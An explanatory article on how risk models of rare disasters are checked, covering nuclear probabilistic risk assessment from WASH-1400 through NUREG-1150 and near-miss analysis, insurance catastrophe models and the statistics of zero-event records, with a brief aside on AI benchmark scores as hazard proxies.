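# Validating models of rare catastrophes in terrorism insurance, nuclear risk and seismic hazard

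## Checking a model when the disaster has hardly ever happened

Insurers, nuclear regulators and earthquake engineers have to make decisions based on the likelihood of events they have seen a few times or never. Reactor cores seldom melt, and a large earthquake may strike a given city once in many centuries. Nobody can work out the frequency of such events just by counting them, so specialists build models that estimate it from other evidence, such as the failure rates of pumps, the physics of storms and the judgment of experts. Over roughly fifty years, these fields have also developed ways to check the models without waiting for the disaster. The checks vary a good deal in strength, and specialists still argue about how much confidence to place in a model that passes one.

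### What the models produce

The standard method in the nuclear industry is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The US government first applied it to a whole nuclear plant in its Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400. Analysts list the ways an accident could start, work out which safety systems would then have to fail, and multiply the frequency of each start by the probabilities of those failures. In an invented example, a plant loses grid power once in 20 years on average, and its backup generators then fail one time in a thousand. That sequence would happen once in 20,000 years on average. A full assessment adds up the frequencies of thousands or even millions of sequences to get the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the fuel.

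Insurers use catastrophe models, programs that simulate many possible disasters and compute the insured losses. NAIC's *Catastrophe Models (Property)* (2024), a page from the association of US state insurance regulators, describes the usual parts. A catalogue holds thousands of simulated storms or earthquakes, each with a location, a strength and an annual rate. Formulas convert wind speed or shaking into damage to each insured building, and the program then applies deductibles and policy limits to get a loss in dollars.

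Both kinds of model yield annual rates, which people often restate as return periods. A return period is the average time between events of at least a given size, and it is the inverse of the annual rate, so a rate of 0.01 gives a return period of 100 years. The term misleads many people, because a "100-year" event can happen in two consecutive years or not happen for centuries. If such events occur at random and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in any given century is about 63%. When the rate is very small, the return period means little as a length of time. A core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year is useful mainly because it can be converted into a probability over a period that someone cares about, such as about 0.4% over forty years of operation.

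An exceedance curve extends the same idea to events of every size by plotting the annual chance of exceeding each level of loss or shaking. NAIC (2024), in a draft of its *Catastrophe Modeling Primer*, gives the example of a portfolio with a 1% chance each year that a single event will cost more than $100 million. That is one point on the curve, and $100 million is the insurer's 100-year probable maximum loss. The term is misleading because the model implies a larger loss about once a century.

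Insurers, regulators and engineers use these numbers to make decisions. Insurers include the average annual loss (total simulated losses divided by the number of simulated years) in their premiums. They use the rare, large losses at the far end of the curve to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. State regulators use the 100-year losses from hurricane and earthquake models when they set the capital an insurer must hold. When a nuclear plant's owner asks to change its licence conditions, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares core damage frequencies with numerical guidelines, but also weighs other evidence. Structural engineers design buildings for a level of shaking read off a hazard curve, often the level with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which has a return period of about 2,475 years.

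### Why counting fails

Until 1992, insurers estimated hurricane losses from their own past claims. When Hurricane Andrew struck Florida that year, the few firms then building catastrophe models projected insured losses of up to $13 billion, which insurers working from historical data found hard to believe. Insured losses came to $15.5 billion, according to the NAIC, and several insurers became insolvent. The episode greatly improved the models' reputation, but because the modelers made their projection after landfall, it tested only their estimates of how much damage a given storm would cause, not how often such storms arrive.

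The claims record can also overstate the risk. An insurer that set its rates on past losses just after a great hurricane would probably charge too much, because the average loss from rare events over a few decades depends mostly on whether one happened in that time.

How long a record would be long enough? The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of any number of events when they occur independently at a constant average rate. If the annual rate is λ, the probability of no events in n years is e^(−λn). Setting this equal to 5% gives the bound:

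e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If no event has occurred in n years, the upper 95% confidence bound on the annual rate is 3/n, because any higher rate would produce n years without an event less than one time in twenty. Doctors call this the rule of three, where n is the number of patients instead of years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of operations.

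To show with 95% confidence that core damage is rarer than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a regulator would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. A fleet of 100 reactors would take 300 years to supply them. All the world's power reactors together had accumulated about 15,200 reactor-years by the end of 2013, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide by NRC staff (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). That record includes several core melts. The typical recent estimate for an American plant in the guide's survey was lower, at about 1 in 20,000, and would take 60,000 accident-free reactor-years to confirm. For the safest new designs, the estimates fall to about 4 in 100 million, which would take 75 million. Insurers and engineers need shorter but still very long records. Confirming that a loss is as rare as once in 250 years takes 750 years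 without one, and confirming the 2,475-year level of shaking at a single site takes more than 7,000 years without stronger shaking.

The method is less useful than even these figures suggest, because a plant well within the limit would often fail the test. Suppose the true core damage frequency is 1 in 20,000, half the limit. The chance of getting through 30,000 reactor-years without an accident is then only 22%, and after a single accident the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Short records also do little to distinguish good models from bad ones. Suppose one model of a fleet gives a rate of 1 in 10,000 and another gives 1 in a million. A clean record of 1,000 reactor-years has a probability of 90% under the first and 99.9% under the second, so it is only weak evidence for the second model over the first.

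The derivation also rests on assumptions that real hazards violate. It assumes a constant rate, which Siu and colleagues concede does not hold for nuclear plants over many years because owners modify them, sometimes after a PRA has exposed a weakness. Insurers face the same problem because building codes and materials change between hurricanes. The derivation also assumes that an event in one period or at one unit does not make another more likely. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 after one earthquake and tsunami, and an analyst who counts three accidents will get a different rate from one who counts one. Finally, adding up years across units treats the units as interchangeable. Estimated core damage frequencies differ by more than a factor of ten among American boiling-water reactors alone, so a pooled rate may not describe any particular plant.

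A natural response is to use what people already know. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs before the data arrive, and updates it with the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through a medical example. Radiologists have given a new contrast agent to 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the reaction rate at 1.8%. But the older agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and if the analyst uses that figure as the prior average for the new agent, with a plausible spread around it, the limit drops to 0.11%. Choosing a "noninformative" prior, meant to express ignorance, does not avoid judgment, because the limit falls anywhere from nearly zero to 1.8% depending on which such prior the analyst picks.

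Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should state their prior knowledge candidly and use it. This is sensible advice for making a decision, but it does not solve the problem of checking a model. When the data contain no events, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, and for a reactor or an earthquake fault the prior comes largely from the model being checked. The updated estimate will then tend to agree with the model whether or not the model is right.

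### Validation, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

Validation means testing a model's output against evidence that nobody used to build it. Calibration means adjusting a model until it fits data, so its agreement with those data afterwards does not validate it. The two are easy to confuse. NRC studies of pumps, valves and other components found failure rates in service generally consistent with those in plant risk assessments. Siu and colleagues remark that this is unsurprising, because analysts had derived the assessments' rates from operating experience. They also mention that early risk assessments took the frequencies of some accident-starting events from expert judgment, and that later operating data showed those frequencies to be too high. This comparison comes much closer to a test, because the data were new and could have shown the experts to be wrong in either direction.

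A third activity, which engineers call verification, is checking only whether the software computes what its designers intended. A tester can recalculate an average annual loss by hand from the simulated losses to confirm that the program added and divided correctly. The program would pass this test even if its catalogue contained half as many hurricanes as the Atlantic produces.

What a validation exercise can settle depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. A drawing pin thrown on a table lands either point up or on its side, and no amount of practice lets anyone predict the next throw. This is random variation, or aleatory uncertainty. The long-run share of throws that land point up has a definite value, which a newcomer does not know but could estimate closely after a thousand throws. Uncertainty about that value is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more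 evidence reduces it. The number of core damage accidents in the next decade is an aleatory uncertainty, and the core damage frequency is an epistemic one. The line between the two is partly a modeling decision, as Siu and colleagues acknowledge, since one analyst may try to explain a process that another treats as random.

Careful studies therefore report a range for the rate as well as a best estimate. In one worked example in the NRC guide, the analyst is 90% sure that a plant's core damage frequency lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per year. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 times higher because the high values in the range pull it up. The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines, so two plants with the same median can fare differently if analysts know less about one of them. A long accident-free record would narrow the range, but very slowly, for the reasons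 above.

### Indirect checks, and the case of AI

NRC staff acknowledge that the accidents being modeled are so rare that the models "cannot be validated against accident statistics". They base their confidence instead on the data behind the models' components, on reviews, and on programs such as inspections and studies of near misses, which have found faults in particular models. These are reasons to trust how an estimate was produced, but they do not test whether it is accurate.

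Other fields have found their own substitutes. Analysts can test the parts of a model separately, or count near misses, which are far more common than accidents. They can look for evidence that an event did not happen, such as a fragile rock still standing where strong shaking would have toppled it. They can also simulate events missing from the historical record, extrapolate from smaller events to larger ones, compare rival models of the same hazard, or submit a model to outside reviewers. Terrorism is among the hardest cases because data on past attacks are sparse and modelers, as NAIC notes, rely on expert judgment to estimate how often attacks will occur and where.

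Artificial intelligence now presents a similar problem. An AI hazard proxy is a test or benchmark whose result stands in for an AI system's ability to contribute to catastrophic harm. A developer might measure how well a system answers questions about growing dangerous viruses, or whether it can break into a practice computer network, and treat a high score as a warning about real attacks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that such scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. A score leaves out who would want to misuse the system, which targets they would choose and what else would have to go right for them. The researchers list establishing a validated link between laboratory scores and real-world risk as a task for future research. Advanced AI systems are recent, so there is little historical data on the harm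 they do. Under the zero-event bound, three years without a catastrophe would exclude only rates above one a year, and even that assumes a constant rate, while developers keep replacing the systems with more capable ones.

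## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and its independent reviews

In the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, hired a contractor to estimate the chance of a reactor disaster. The contractor had very little operating data and could rule out only rates above one major accident in 500 years of operation. A second, much lower estimate, based partly on judgment, put the frequency between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC's regulatory staff considered both estimates useless.

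In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a more serious attempt. The agency's technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The agency also had political reasons to go ahead. Opponents of nuclear power often quoted a 1957 government report that described a hypothetical accident killing 3,400 people but gave no firm probability for it. In 1971 a federal court had ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews.

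The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, took about 60 people three years and cost some $4 million. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its probabilities had a stated uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction, which gives a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. For the 100 reactors it projected would be running by about 1980, the central estimate implied a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

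### Event trees and fault trees

The team started from events that disrupt a reactor, such as a broken coolant pipe or a loss of outside power. For each, they drew an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. After a pipe break, the first branch might depend on whether the plant has electric power, and the next on whether the emergency pumps deliver water to the core. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. The team added up the frequencies of the sequences that ended in melted fuel and got 1 in 20,000.

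The branch probabilities were harder to estimate, because nobody had enough records of whole emergency cooling systems failing. The team therefore used fault trees, which engineers at Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the US missile program. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a system to the failures of parts that could cause it. An "and" gate joins failures that must all happen to cause the next failure up the tree, and analysts multiply their probabilities if the failures are independent. An "or" gate joins failures that can each cause it alone, and analysts can add their probabilities when they are small. The bottom level of the tree consists of pump, valve and pipe failures and human mistakes, for which some records exist.

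The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose that a plant has two emergency pumps, that either one can cool the core alone, and that each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that one pump failure in ten comes from something that disables both pumps, such as a technician fitting the same wrong part to each. This is a common-cause failure. It has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and it enters the fault tree through an "or" gate beside the independent failures:

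0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108

The system is now about 11 times more likely to fail, although each pump is exactly as reliable as before. If the pipe break that calls for the pumps happens once in 1,000 years, the frequency of the whole sequence rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 925,000 per year. Adding a third pump helps much less than one might expect:

| Pumps | All failures independent | 1% of failures disable every pump | 10% of failures disable every pump |
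|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |

A third pump makes the system 100 times more reliable if the pumps fail independently, but it makes almost no difference if a tenth of the failures are shared. The shared fraction is also much harder to measure than a single pump's failure rate. In this example, a tester would see an ordinary failure once in 100 attempts but a shared one only once in 1,000, and real safety equipment is often more reliable than that.

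### The Lewis Committee

Officials and the industry used WASH-1400 as evidence that nuclear power was safe. Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy, thought they relied on it too heavily. At his request the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC in 1975, appointed a review group in July 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The NRC asked the group to clarify what the study had achieved, assess other specialists' comments on it, examine how well developed the method was, and recommend whether and how regulators should use the method.

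The seven members included past critics of the study, past defenders and people new to the debate. They came from universities, national laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body. They were not fully independent, since one member, Robert Budnitz, became deputy director of the NRC's research office a month before the group reported. The group took testimony for a year and checked selected calculations, but did not attempt a new estimate.

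Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged WASH-1400's method sound and the study a substantial advance. They rejected the claim that fault trees are flawed in principle, since a fault tree is only a way of applying logic. They also credited Rasmussen's team with showing that small pipe breaks, operating disturbances and human errors contribute heavily to the risk. They criticized the NRC for not changing its research and inspection priorities to match.

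They were much harsher about the numbers. Their best-known example concerns the chance that three adjacent control rods all fail to enter a boiling-water reactor when operators need to shut it down. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. Rasmussen's team could not calculate the common-cause failures directly, so they worked out a lower and an upper bound and took the geometric mean, the square root of the product:

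Lower bound, all three rods fail independently: (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹²

Upper bound, one failure in 100 affects all three: 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

Estimate: √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The group wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound is far too low, because rods in the same reactor share a design and a maintenance crew, yet including it makes the estimate a thousand times smaller than the upper bound. An ordinary average of the two bounds would have been 500 times the geometric mean.

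The group preferred to start from an actual failure. A test at an American-designed reactor in Germany had found that the shutdown system did not work, and the NRC's staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years of experience. If monthly tests find such a fault after two weeks on average, the system is unavailable about 6 parts in 100,000 of the time, which is four to five times the failure probability in WASH-1400. A single event is weak evidence, but it concerns real shutdown systems, including whatever common causes of failure affect them.

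Lewis and colleagues defended the study's use of expert opinion for many of its probabilities, which critics had objected to. They argued that experienced people can judge probabilities well, as the betting odds on horse races show, and that Rasmussen's team had asked experts only about individual steps in an accident, not about the chance of a core melt as a whole. They also thought that fitting nearly all the data to one type of curve would cause errors of no more than a factor of two or three. They objected more to basing some distributions on only a few data points and to the treatment of differences between plants. Rasmussen's team had studied only two reactors in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and then applied the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty. Many of those others lacked an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of one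 type of core melt by a factor of ten at Peach Bottom, a boiling-water plant.

In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed that a common cause could disable a range of safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping their cables apart. After five and a half hours, the last four relief valves failed because the tank that supplied compressed air to all of them had run out, and operators lost the ability to keep the reactor at low pressure. In an appendix, Rasmussen's team assumed that the valves fail at random with an average life of five and a half hours, and estimated a 63% chance that they could have failed earlier, when the reactor needed more cooling. The group pointed out that the same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15%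 chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

Browns Ferry also shows why the group could not tell whether WASH-1400's treatment of human error made its risk estimate too high or too low. A human mistake started the fire, but operators saved the reactor by improvising. WASH-1400 largely left out such improvisation, which would make its estimate too high, but it may also have missed some serious operator errors, which would make it too low. The group saw no easy way to weigh these effects against each other, and admitted that none of its members specialized in human error.

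Outside experts had only a limited chance to catch these problems earlier. The team sent out a draft in August 1974 and received about 90 letters of comment, but the time for review was short, most of the people competent to do it worked for the nuclear industry, and the report was nearly a foot thick, with no index. The group noted that readers had to go from appendix to appendix to follow a calculation. The team's replies to comments were often defensive. One reviewer told the group that his company had counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 of them remained in the final version.

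In another reply, the team defended fault trees with 50 published comparisons between predicted and observed failure rates, all of which agreed to within a factor of 4. But the predictions were for simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate is the known failure rate of a single part. The comparisons hardly tested whether fault trees can combine the failure rates of many parts that may not fail independently, which is what matters in a reactor.

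The executive summary, the part that most policymakers and members of the public read, drew the most severe criticism. It compares 100 reactors with meteorites and gives the 100 reactors together about the same chance as meteorites of killing 1,000 or more people, roughly one in a million per year. The reactor figure covers only deaths soon after an accident. The summary also estimates that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would initially cause about 170 cancers a year. Most of the cancers would occur over a few decades, so the total could reach the thousands. Reviewers had often asked the team to label the charts "early fatalities" but got no response.

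The group's finding was narrower than many people later assumed. They were certain that the team had understated the uncertainty, and thought a factor of 5 was too small, but they could not say by how much, or whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. Lewis repeated this in a January 1979 television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He said he had no reason to think that Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure they had "greatly understated the uncertainty", and he believed that Rasmussen agreed.

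Wider uncertainty still matters to a regulator that uses the mean, as the NRC now does. WASH-1400 gives medians. If its bounds mark the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), a median of 1 in 20,000 with a factor of 5 on each side has a mean of about 1 in 12,000. Widening the factor to 25 without changing the median raises the mean to about 1 in 3,000.

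Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist in the group, went further than the other members. He doubted that applying the method to something as complex as a nuclear plant could give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. That limit was weak at the time, because the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without one, which excludes only rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year under the zero-event bound. His colleagues were divided. Some thought that unidentified accident sequences could add at most a small multiple to the estimate, since such sequences should have started to appear as near misses. The group asked the NRC to analyze any such near misses, and this advice led to the agency's Accident Sequence Precursor program.

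### The reaction, and Three Mile Island

The NRC responded on 18 January 1979 with a policy statement, which its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not regard the numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable. They also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. They allowed the staff to use the study's probabilities to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the principal basis for a regulatory decision.

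Both sides interpreted the NRC's position in their own favor. On *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, a vice-president of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse denied that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement, and said that the industry's safety rested on engineering standards older than the study. Henry Kendall, a physicist and a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that the NRC had repudiated the study's central findings, which he called "technically bankrupt". His organization's *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), which he said thirteen people had worked on, had challenged those findings two years earlier. Kendall argued that the uncertainty was now so large that nobody could rule out that reactors were dangerous, though he did not claim to have shown that they were. He said the NRC should review every operating reactor and shut some of them down. This follows from the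 Lewis findings only if the industry bears the burden of proof, and Lewis himself did not think his report justified re-examining every plant.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, an accident destroyed the core of the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated it noted that WASH-1400 had ranked this type of accident as the most probable for a similar reactor. An NRC review committee under Herbert Kouts said this in effect confirmed a prediction, and credited the accident with turning the NRC back towards risk assessment (Taylor 1990, *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*). The accident released far less radioactive material than people familiar with WASH-1400 expected, which suggested that the study had overestimated the consequences of at least some core melts.

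The Three Mile Island accident gave the critics some evidence that the study's estimate of core-melt frequency was too low, though one early accident does not refute it. If American commercial reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by then, the chance of a core melt in that time would have been about 2.5% at the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 12% at its upper bound of 1 in 4,000. The accident therefore supported the study's ranking of accidents more than its estimate of the total core-melt frequency, which fits the Lewis group's advice to trust the method more for comparisons than for absolute numbers.

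The industry's own analysts thought the total was too high. EPRI compared its earlier reviews with the Lewis report and concluded that WASH-1400 could not have understated the risk by as much as a factor of 4, and that its mean was most likely 12 times too high. If the mean is taken as 1 in 12,000 per reactor-year, the true rate would be about 1 in 150,000, and the chance of a core melt in 500 reactor-years would be about 0.3%. The Three Mile Island accident is hard to reconcile with such a low rate. EPRI also found the study's error bars too small by a factor of 13, so it largely agreed with Lewis about the uncertainty.

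*WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, published in *Nuclear Technology* in 1981, disputes even the finding on uncertainty. It concludes from the operating record of commercial reactors worldwide and US Navy reactors that the study's median could not be low by more than a factor of 4. A count of core melts alone could not have supported so tight a limit. Four times the median is 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, and excluding that rate with 95% confidence takes 15,000 reactor-years without a core melt, which is about the total operating time of the world's power reactors by 2013.

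### NUREG-1150

The low release at Three Mile Island led the NRC to study releases again, and then to redo the whole analysis for five plants: Surry and Peach Bottom, which WASH-1400 had covered, and Sequoyah, Grand Gulf and Zion. Sandia National Laboratories led the work, known as NUREG-1150. It improved on WASH-1400 mainly in how it handled uncertainty. Analysts gave each important uncertain quantity a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer then drew one value from each distribution, calculated the risk, and repeated this many times. The spread of the results showed the combined uncertainty.

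The NRC published a first draft of NUREG-1150, its later study of reactor risk, in February 1987, and three formal peer reviews in the United States found defects in the methods. Most reviewers criticized the project's informal way of collecting expert opinion. They also disliked the charts, which showed the range of each result but left out the mean, the median and the shape of the distribution. The NRC had the analysis redone for a second draft in 1989. This time the project assembled panels of experts from laboratories, universities, government and industry, and elicitation specialists trained them to express their beliefs as probabilities. The experts heard presentations on each issue and had several weeks to study it. Each then gave an opinion in a private interview and wrote down the reasons. The project averaged the answers with equal weights.

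In June 1989 the NRC set up the Kouts committee to review this second draft. The committee judged the new procedure better than the usual practice, in which analysts make informal judgments and may not record them. But it was uneasy about how far the project had relied on opinion, and doubted whether another set of experts would give the same answers. It found that the panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience. Some members had to supply several thousand numbers each. The experts split into two widely separated camps on when the seals of the main coolant pumps would fail, a question that engineers could settle by experiment. Experts had also estimated how a containment building would fail if pressure rose over hours. When the project later needed an answer for a rise over seconds, Sandia's staff extended those estimates without going back to the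 panel.

The earthquake estimates in NUREG-1150 show how much a single expert can affect an average. One of the two sets of hazard estimates came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which asked five seismologists to weight eight models of how shaking fades with distance. Four of them gave one model no weight, while the fifth, who had created it, gave it all of his. The model therefore received a fifth of the total weight, and the Kouts committee identified it as the dominant reason Livermore's hazard estimates were consistently higher than EPRI's. In an invented example where four experts put the rate of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 per year and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 4,800 and the median is 1 in 100,000, whether the fifth expert is mistaken or is the only one who is right.

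The detailed programs that simulate how radioactive material escapes needed too much computing power to run thousands of times, so the project ran them perhaps ten or twenty times per plant and used simple equations, fitted to those runs, for the rest. Sandia and another laboratory compared the simple equations with more detailed calculations and found reasonable agreement, which they regarded as validation. The comparison showed that the simple equations added little error of their own, but it was not validation in the sense used here, because the detailed programs are models too.

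The committee checked procedure more than results. Its members said they could not repeat the analyses or assess whether the results were complete or correct. Not all of them were outsiders. Kouts had served on the Lewis group, William Kastenberg had chaired the most thorough review of the first draft, and Rasmussen himself was a member. The committee called the work generally state of the art and recommended publication, but listed what it left out, including sabotage, accidents that begin while a reactor is shut down, and the quality of a plant's management. Because of these omissions, it advised caution about any very low core damage frequency.

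NUREG-1150's results can be compared directly with those of 1975 only for Surry and Peach Bottom, and only for median estimates of accidents that start inside the plant. The committee's figures for Zion, in Illinois, allow a rougher comparison. NUREG-1150 put Zion's mean core damage frequency at about 3.4 in 10,000 per year, and 85% of that came from one weakness. If the plant lost a certain supply of cooling water, the seals of its main coolant pumps could fail and drain the reactor. The owner promised better seals, a more reliable water supply and new procedures. With those changes, the estimate dropped to about 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000, comparable to the other pressurized-water reactors in the study. Although this is a mean and the 1975 figure is a median, the two studies give rates of the same order for this type of reactor.

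This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both studies build their estimates from event trees and fault trees, and both leave out sabotage. If two teams take the failure rate of a valve from the same records, and the records miss half the failures, both will underestimate the risk and their answers will still match. Enough years of reactor operation would reveal the error, because meltdowns would happen more often than either team predicted. A close match can also hide differences between the studies. Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to core melts at Surry was a problem with check valves, which owners of the affected reactors had corrected by 1978. An identical analysis of the improved plant should have given a lower figure, so a later study could reproduce the old total only by finding new risks or estimating the old ones differently.

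Some of these studies' findings are easier to check than the totals. An engineer can trace the pipes to confirm that Zion's pump seals depended on one supply of cooling water, and can test how long the seals last without it. Neither check would establish how often the water supply fails, but the owner did not need a precise figure to decide that the seals were worth replacing.

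## Nuclear risk estimates against component failures, near misses and core melts

Analysts can compare a reactor risk assessment with how often single components fail, how often several things go wrong together without damaging the core, and how often a core melts. Component failures are common enough to measure well, but analysts can learn little from them about whole accidents. Very few cores have melted, so there is little data for testing the final estimate directly.

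### Component failures

Nuclear plants test their emergency diesel generators regularly, often once a month, so a large fleet soon produces thousands of starts and many hours of running. Analysts pool the failure counts from many plants to estimate the probability that a generator fails to start and the hourly rate at which a running generator fails. Siu and colleagues object to pooling whole plants but consider pooling approximately valid for components such as generators, which differ much less from one plant to the next than whole plants do.

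One plant may have seen only a few failures of its own, so its analysts usually start from the fleet's experience and update it with theirs. They can express the fleet's experience as a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that cannot be negative. It has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/β. If a component fails at random at a constant rate λ, the update multiplies the prior by the Poisson probability of seeing k failures in T hours:

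Prior: λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ)

Probability of the data: λ^k × e^(−λT)

Product: λ^(α+k−1) × e^(−(β+T)λ)

The product is another gamma distribution, with α + k in place of α and β + T in place of β. In effect, the original distribution represents α failures already seen in β hours.

Suppose the fleet's experience gives α = 2 and β = 2,000 hours, or one failure per 1,000 hours of running. A plant then records three failures in 1,000 hours, which alone would give a rate of one per 333 hours. The updated mean is (2 + 3) / (2,000 + 1,000), or one per 600 hours, and the 90% range narrows from a factor of 13 to about 5. If the plant needs the generator for 24 hours after losing grid power, the chance that it fails while running rises from about 2.4% to about 4%.

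This update calibrates the original estimate. To test that estimate, the analyst has to calculate, before updating, how likely three or more failures would be. Under the prior above, the chance in 1,000 hours is 11%, so the plant's record gives little reason to reject the fleet's figure.

Comparing whole safety systems is more demanding, because a system's several pumps or generators can fail together. NRC-sponsored analysts estimated the reliability of five types of system from operating records. Siu and colleagues report that the results for four were reasonably consistent with the risk assessments, but the records for the fifth were too sparse for a proper comparison.

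Even perfect component failure rates would leave much of a risk assessment untested, including its assumptions about how often components fail together. At the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads leaked from water-treatment equipment into a storage tank and clogged the suction strainers of the emergency feedwater pumps, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). The beads affected both the electric pumps and the steam-driven one, although their different power sources should have made them less likely to fail together. A more extreme case is Fukushima, where the 2011 tsunami disabled twelve of the 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year and they failed independently, twelve would fail together about once in 100 billion years, according to Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear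 accidents* (2014).

Component records also leave out much of what people do. At Davis-Besse in Ohio in 1985, the reactor lost its normal feedwater, and operators then mistakenly shut off the emergency supply to both steam generators. Failure rates also cannot reveal accident sequences that analysts never thought of. Early assessments concentrated on reactors running at power, until a French study found that the core damage frequency during shutdown could be comparable to that at power under some conditions.

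### Near misses

In May 1985, maintenance work at the Hatch plant in Georgia accidentally set off a water spray in the control room's ventilation system, and water fell onto an electrical panel. A relief valve opened four times and stuck open on the fourth. The moisture also disabled one of the systems that pump water into the reactor at high pressure, while another was already out of service for maintenance. The core was undamaged, but the NRC puts the event's conditional core damage probability at 2 in 1,000.

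A conditional core damage probability is the chance that, given what went wrong, enough of the remaining defences would also have failed for the core to be damaged. The NRC calculates it through its Accident Sequence Precursor program, which began in 1979 on the Lewis Committee's advice. Analysts screen the reports that plant owners must file about operating events. For events that look serious, they use the NRC's own risk model of the plant, treating the failures that happened as certain and leaving the other equipment at its usual failure probabilities.

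In an invented example, a plant with two diesel generators loses grid power and one generator fails. The other has a 4% chance of failing, and if it does, there is a 10% chance that operators cannot restore power in time:

Conditional core damage probability = 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004

Often the plant keeps running normally and its staff simply find a piece of equipment broken. The analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose that the same plant loses grid power once in 20 years on average, and that one generator is out of order for three months:

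With one generator: 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.00005

With both generators: 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.000002

Increase = 0.000048

The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if the score is at least 1 in 1,000.

The score depends heavily on judgment, particularly about common-cause failures. An analyst who thinks one generator failure in ten affects both generators would raise the second generator's failure probability from 4% to about 14%. That would more than triple the score for the loss of power, from 0.004 to 0.014.

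Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, applied an early version of this method to American reactors from 1969 to 1979. They screened about 19,400 reports, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. They then divided the sum of the conditional probabilities by the period's 432 reactor-years and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. This is 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

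Three events account for most of the total. The accident at Three Mile Island damaged the core, so it counts as 1 and contributes 1/432, or 2.3 in 1,000, which is about half of the upper figure. In the NRC's current list, the Browns Ferry fire scores 0.4 and a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California scores 0.3. Instruments at Rancho Seco lost power and wrongly showed that the steam generators held enough water, so operators delayed sending more and the generators boiled dry.

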